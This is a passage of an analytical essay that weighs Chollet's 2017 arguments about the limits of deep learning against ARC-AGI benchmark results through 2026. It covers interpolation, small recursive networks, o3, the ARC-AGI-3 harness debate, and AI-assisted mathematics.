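Another criticism concerns Chollet's premise that networks generalize by interpolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a standard definition, under which a network interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates when it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points. For points on a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The paper argues that with more than 100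 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull, so networks that succeed on new pictures must be extrapolating.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 points with 784 independent coordinates each. A new point has about a 79% chance of setting a record high or low in at least one coordinate, which is enough to put it outside the convex hull of the training set. Real pixels are not independent, but the tendency is the same.

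Chollet answers in *Deep Learning with Python* that he means interpolation along the data manifold. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually produces a smudge that is not a digit, so the convex hull, which contains such averages, is a poor test of his claim. If 1,000 training points on a circle are joined into a polygon, which is their convex hull, any new point on the circle lies outside the polygon, although it sits between two very close neighbours along the curve. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), a blog post named after the paper, explains that the paper's result holds whatever the dimension of the underlying manifold.

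Balestriero and colleagues extended their argument to the spaces inside networks, where the data might be better organized. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot examined the last hidden layer of typical networks and found that its activity had only a few underlying dimensions. Measured in those dimensions, most test points did lie inside the hull of the training points. A test point's distance from the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it lay inside the hull, which is roughly what Chollet's term "local generalization" suggests.

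Chollet has the stronger argument about pictures. His answer is harder to apply to language or code, because nobody has an independent description of the manifold for either, so a critic cannot check whether a surprising success was interpolation.

### Learning from a few examples

Chollet's remaining premise is that a network needs a dense sample of training examples. An ARC puzzle usually has three demonstrations, so by that premise gradient descent should fail on it. Yet several small networks have solved a fair proportion of the puzzles without pretraining on text or using an LLM.

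The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, starts with a draft answer and working notes stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, revises the answer, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. According to ARC Prize (2025), it has 7 million weights and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and starts afresh on every puzzle. It uses gradient descent to look for the shortest description of the puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

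A developer named Vakde then matched TRM with a fairly ordinary transformer. The model, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Vakde concludes that TRM's repeated cycles are unnecessary, and disputes TRM's figure of 7 million weights because TRM also trains more than 100 million weights that encode its inputs.

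All three systems train on the demonstrations that come with the test puzzles. This form of test-time adaptation is legitimate because the demonstrations are there to be learned from and the answers to the test grids stay hidden. TRM and Vakde's model also train on many puzzles at once. When Vakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%, so more than half of the successes depended on training on other puzzles. Recoloured and rotated copies of the demonstrations provided more training data.

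The scores are well below the 64.2% that people averaged on the same public puzzles. Even so, 20% is far more than the dense-sampling premise would lead us to expect from a network that learns from one puzzle at a time. The networks did this well partly because people built useful assumptions into them. Vakde's score, for example, dropped to 24% without a position encoding suited to grids.

Chollet and colleagues see these systems, like Jack Cole's before them, as a kind of program synthesis, in which training adjusts the weights until they encode a program that solves the task. That is a reasonable description, but it removes much of the contrast Chollet drew in 2017 between deep learning and program synthesis. *Deep learning as program synthesis* goes further and proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data. If that is right, Chollet's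 preferred alternative has been part of deep learning from the start. The evidence for this proposal so far comes mostly from small networks and narrow tasks.

Discrete search remains competitive, however. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network. Like CompressARC, AlexNot looks for a short description of each puzzle, but it searches by evolving programs, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. CompressARC scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

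Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, and reached 31.53% on the contest website's leaderboard. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private puzzles in 2025. The two scores may come from different hidden puzzles, so the gap only roughly shows how much the search added.

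## What AI systems have done since, and how each side reads it

In June 2024, within a week of ARC Prize's launch, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research used OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve about 50% of a set of public puzzles, compared with about 5% when the model answered directly. As *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* explains, Greenblatt had the model write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the demonstrations, and kept the ones that gave the right outputs. This method was close to the program search guided by a deep network that Chollet was recommending, and Greenblatt had designed the search by hand.

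### From o3 to the grand prize

The next jump came from o3, an OpenAI model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version on 100 semi-private puzzles, which it does not publish but must send to outside companies to test their models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

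In his analysis, Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. The higher score passed the 80% mark from his interview with Patel six months earlier. But OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, so the result did not meet his condition that nobody train the model for the test. Chollet did not consider o3 a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

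The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, which used less computing power and had no direct training on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned. On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out a month earlier, it scored under 3%. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same format but combine more rules, and people need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

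Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the contest winner, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, and that the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20. The company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by adding a loop that checked and revised its answers, at about $31 per puzzle. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5%. Contest entries, which run under strict hardware limits, reached similar scores in December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

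Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC puzzles show people those digits as those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how such practice could work. A developer has a model generate new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this for millions of puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, but does not know how much it helped. To the extent that it helped, the models succeeded through the dense sampling that Chollet had said deep networks need.

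### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly to escape this problem. It has 135 hand-made games, of which only 25 are public, and ARC Prize deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

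The score for each level compares the model with a typical person among those who completed it:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize ends a model's attempt at a level once the model has used five times as many actions as the person.

No model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Their mistakes looked much like the ones Chollet's account would predict. They noticed what a single action did but failed to infer a rule of the game from it, and they repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Breakout and Pong. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a false theory of what a click did, carried the theory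 into the second level, and never recovered.

Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. In the second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions even after models began to win. This result matters more for Chollet's theory than the earlier ones because it measures efficiency as well as skill. But the count covers only experience within the game, not what the model learned in training. People were also still much cheaper, at about $13 per game before bonuses, compared with about $342 per game for the 99.9% run, which cost $18,817 for 55 games.

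The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. After each move, it keeps the notes in the model's visible reply but discards the hidden reasoning. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the hidden reasoning and condense the record when it grows too long.

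OpenAI had already made the case for these features in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completes all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), Constantin objects to a widely repeated comparison of Astra's higher score, 99.9%, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had played with the standard harness. Constantin also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

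The harness clearly affects scores a great deal, but that doesn't make the higher score illegitimate. ARC Prize originally objected to software engineered for particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Preserving a model's reasoning, by contrast, is useful for almost any long task, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI's set-up therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness seems fairer for comparing companies.

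One odd result also supports this. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at an effort of "none" and only 17.5% at "low", perhaps because at "none" it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which it could still use on the next move. Models are also getting better at working within the harness's limits. By December 2026, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that harness and 100% with OpenAI's features.

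### The tasks and forecasts of 2017

Several claims in Chollet's posts can be checked against evidence from outside ARC. For programming, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes to software projects on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic published its newest model's score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For brittleness, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong.

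The most famous reasoning result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the proof.

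| Claim or forecast in 2017 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A deep network cannot turn a product description into code | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 |
| Long-term planning is out of reach | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's features |
| Reasoning is out of reach, whatever the amount of data | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Deep networks are brittle | The five best models got 96% to 98% of easy questions right on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently |
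| Networks with built-in loops and other primitives will be more useful than systems that write source code | LLMs write source code directly, and developers use them widely for it |
| Program-like models will need training methods beyond backpropagation | Reinforcement learning trains LLMs to reason, but still uses backpropagation to adjust the weights |

Chollet's claim about programming has failed. FrontierCode tests the ability to change existing projects, which is easier than producing a whole codebase from a description, but Chollet had ruled out programming "no matter how much data" a network received. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, from his own foundation, now predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering. He removed the codebase example from the third edition of his textbook, which looks like a tacit concession, but he kept the argument from continuity that had led him to the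 mistaken conclusion about code.

In mathematics, the dispute is over how much the human contributed. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, argues that the proof took months of expert guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, Chollet's co-author on HolStep, who credits Alpöge with making the right choices at the right time.

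That may be true of this proof, but not of AI mathematics in general. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Mathematicians can't have spent months steering the model towards each one. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are the easiest kind of result to find by a lucky search.

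Chollet's argument about brittleness has held up better. The best models still score about ten points lower when they have to answer easy questions consistently. However, errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so much of the weakness is in perception rather than reasoning.

Chollet was also partly right about training. A chain of thought consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't be computed through it directly. Reinforcement learning gets around this by letting the model attempt a problem many times, then making the tokens in its successful attempts more likely. Chollet had listed reinforcement learning among the possible methods, but he had not foreseen how much it would achieve with an ordinary LLM.

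### Whether networks learned to reason or engineers added reasoning

These results have two common readings. One is that trained networks reason, so the 2017 claim was wrong. The other is that networks succeeded only once they had the loops, search and symbols that Chollet's second post called for.

Chollet took the second view of o3 from the start. He suggested, though he admitted that he was speculating, that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought rather than only retrieving stored programs, presumably with another model evaluating which are promising. He said this differed from what he had proposed in two ways. A computer cannot run a chain of thought and check it against the demonstrations, so a model has to evaluate it and may be wrong. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had labelled, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo,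 had learned by playing against itself.

People who build such models disagreed. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, who described o3's predecessor o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning) and said o3 resulted from more such training. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called combining search with reinforcement learning a "dead end" and preferred models that generate their reasoning one token at a time.

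ARC Prize's token counts give a rough picture of how o3 used extra computing. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 per attempt. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle it used 5.7 billion, again about 56,000 per attempt. The extra computing therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones, and it added only 12 points to a score of 75.7%. Somebody at OpenAI had to choose the number of attempts and how to combine them. But o3 achieved most of its improvement over GPT-4o's 5% with only six attempts per puzzle, though training on ARC puzzles probably helped too. The counts don't show whether o3 did some kind of search within each attempt.

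In 2017 Chollet objected that a programmer had fixed a recurrent network's loop in advance, and the objection still applies to LLMs. But training determines what a model does with the loop, including when it tries another hypothesis, backtracks or stops. If McAleese's description is right, o3 succeeded mainly because of new training, and Chollet was wrong to conclude that it "proves that architecture is everything".

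Chollet's claim that a bigger GPT-4 would not have been enough is better supported. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the newest LLMs of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without some form of test-time adaptation.

The same question about symbols applies to Astra's notes. In the standard harness, Astra tracked each game in a shorthand of its own. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works.

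The prompt ARC Prize published for the standard harness suggests no notation. It tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its reply will carry over to the next turn. So Astra came up with the shorthand itself, and as far as outsiders can tell, it did so with weights set by gradient descent. This supports Marcus and Chollet's view that symbols are useful for such problems, but it counts against the stronger view that engineers have to build the symbols in. LLMs train on enormous amounts of code and algebra written by people, so Astra did not invent symbolic notation from nothing.

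Other systems fit the second reading much better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with the harness and 13.33% without it on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small LLM that plays by writing and running Python. In both cases, people designed the procedure and an ordinary interpreter executed the symbolic part.

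The two readings are hard to distinguish for long, because developers tend to build such procedures into the models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain of thought, which began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3 and which OpenAI later trained into o1. The paper predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would also be built into models. Two months after Zeng and colleagues published their results, Astra scored 99.9% on the private games with a way to retain its thinking but no outside program to structure it.

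Chollet still favors the approach in the second post, and in January 2025 he and Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory that combines deep learning with program synthesis. But his claims about what current systems cannot do have narrowed. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, he and his colleagues at ARC Prize accept that reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying LLM knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check the answers. They find it strange that the models need this knowledge, because in their view human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. That contrast seems overstated, since people also reason much better about subjects they know.

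The conditions fit the successes in mathematics and programming, where proof checkers and software tests can verify answers, and Marcus also expects Astra to do best in such fields. They fit Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 less well. Completing a level gives clear feedback, but ARC Prize designed the games so that prior knowledge would be of little use. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, which would explain the result, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

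The paper also described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came seven months later. According to Faisal, ARC Prize sees the year's mathematics as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalized them. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027.

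A critic could fairly complain that ARC Prize moves the target after every success. ARC Prize replies that it always meant to. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, how quickly AI systems master the tests matters more than any one score. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about fifteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months.
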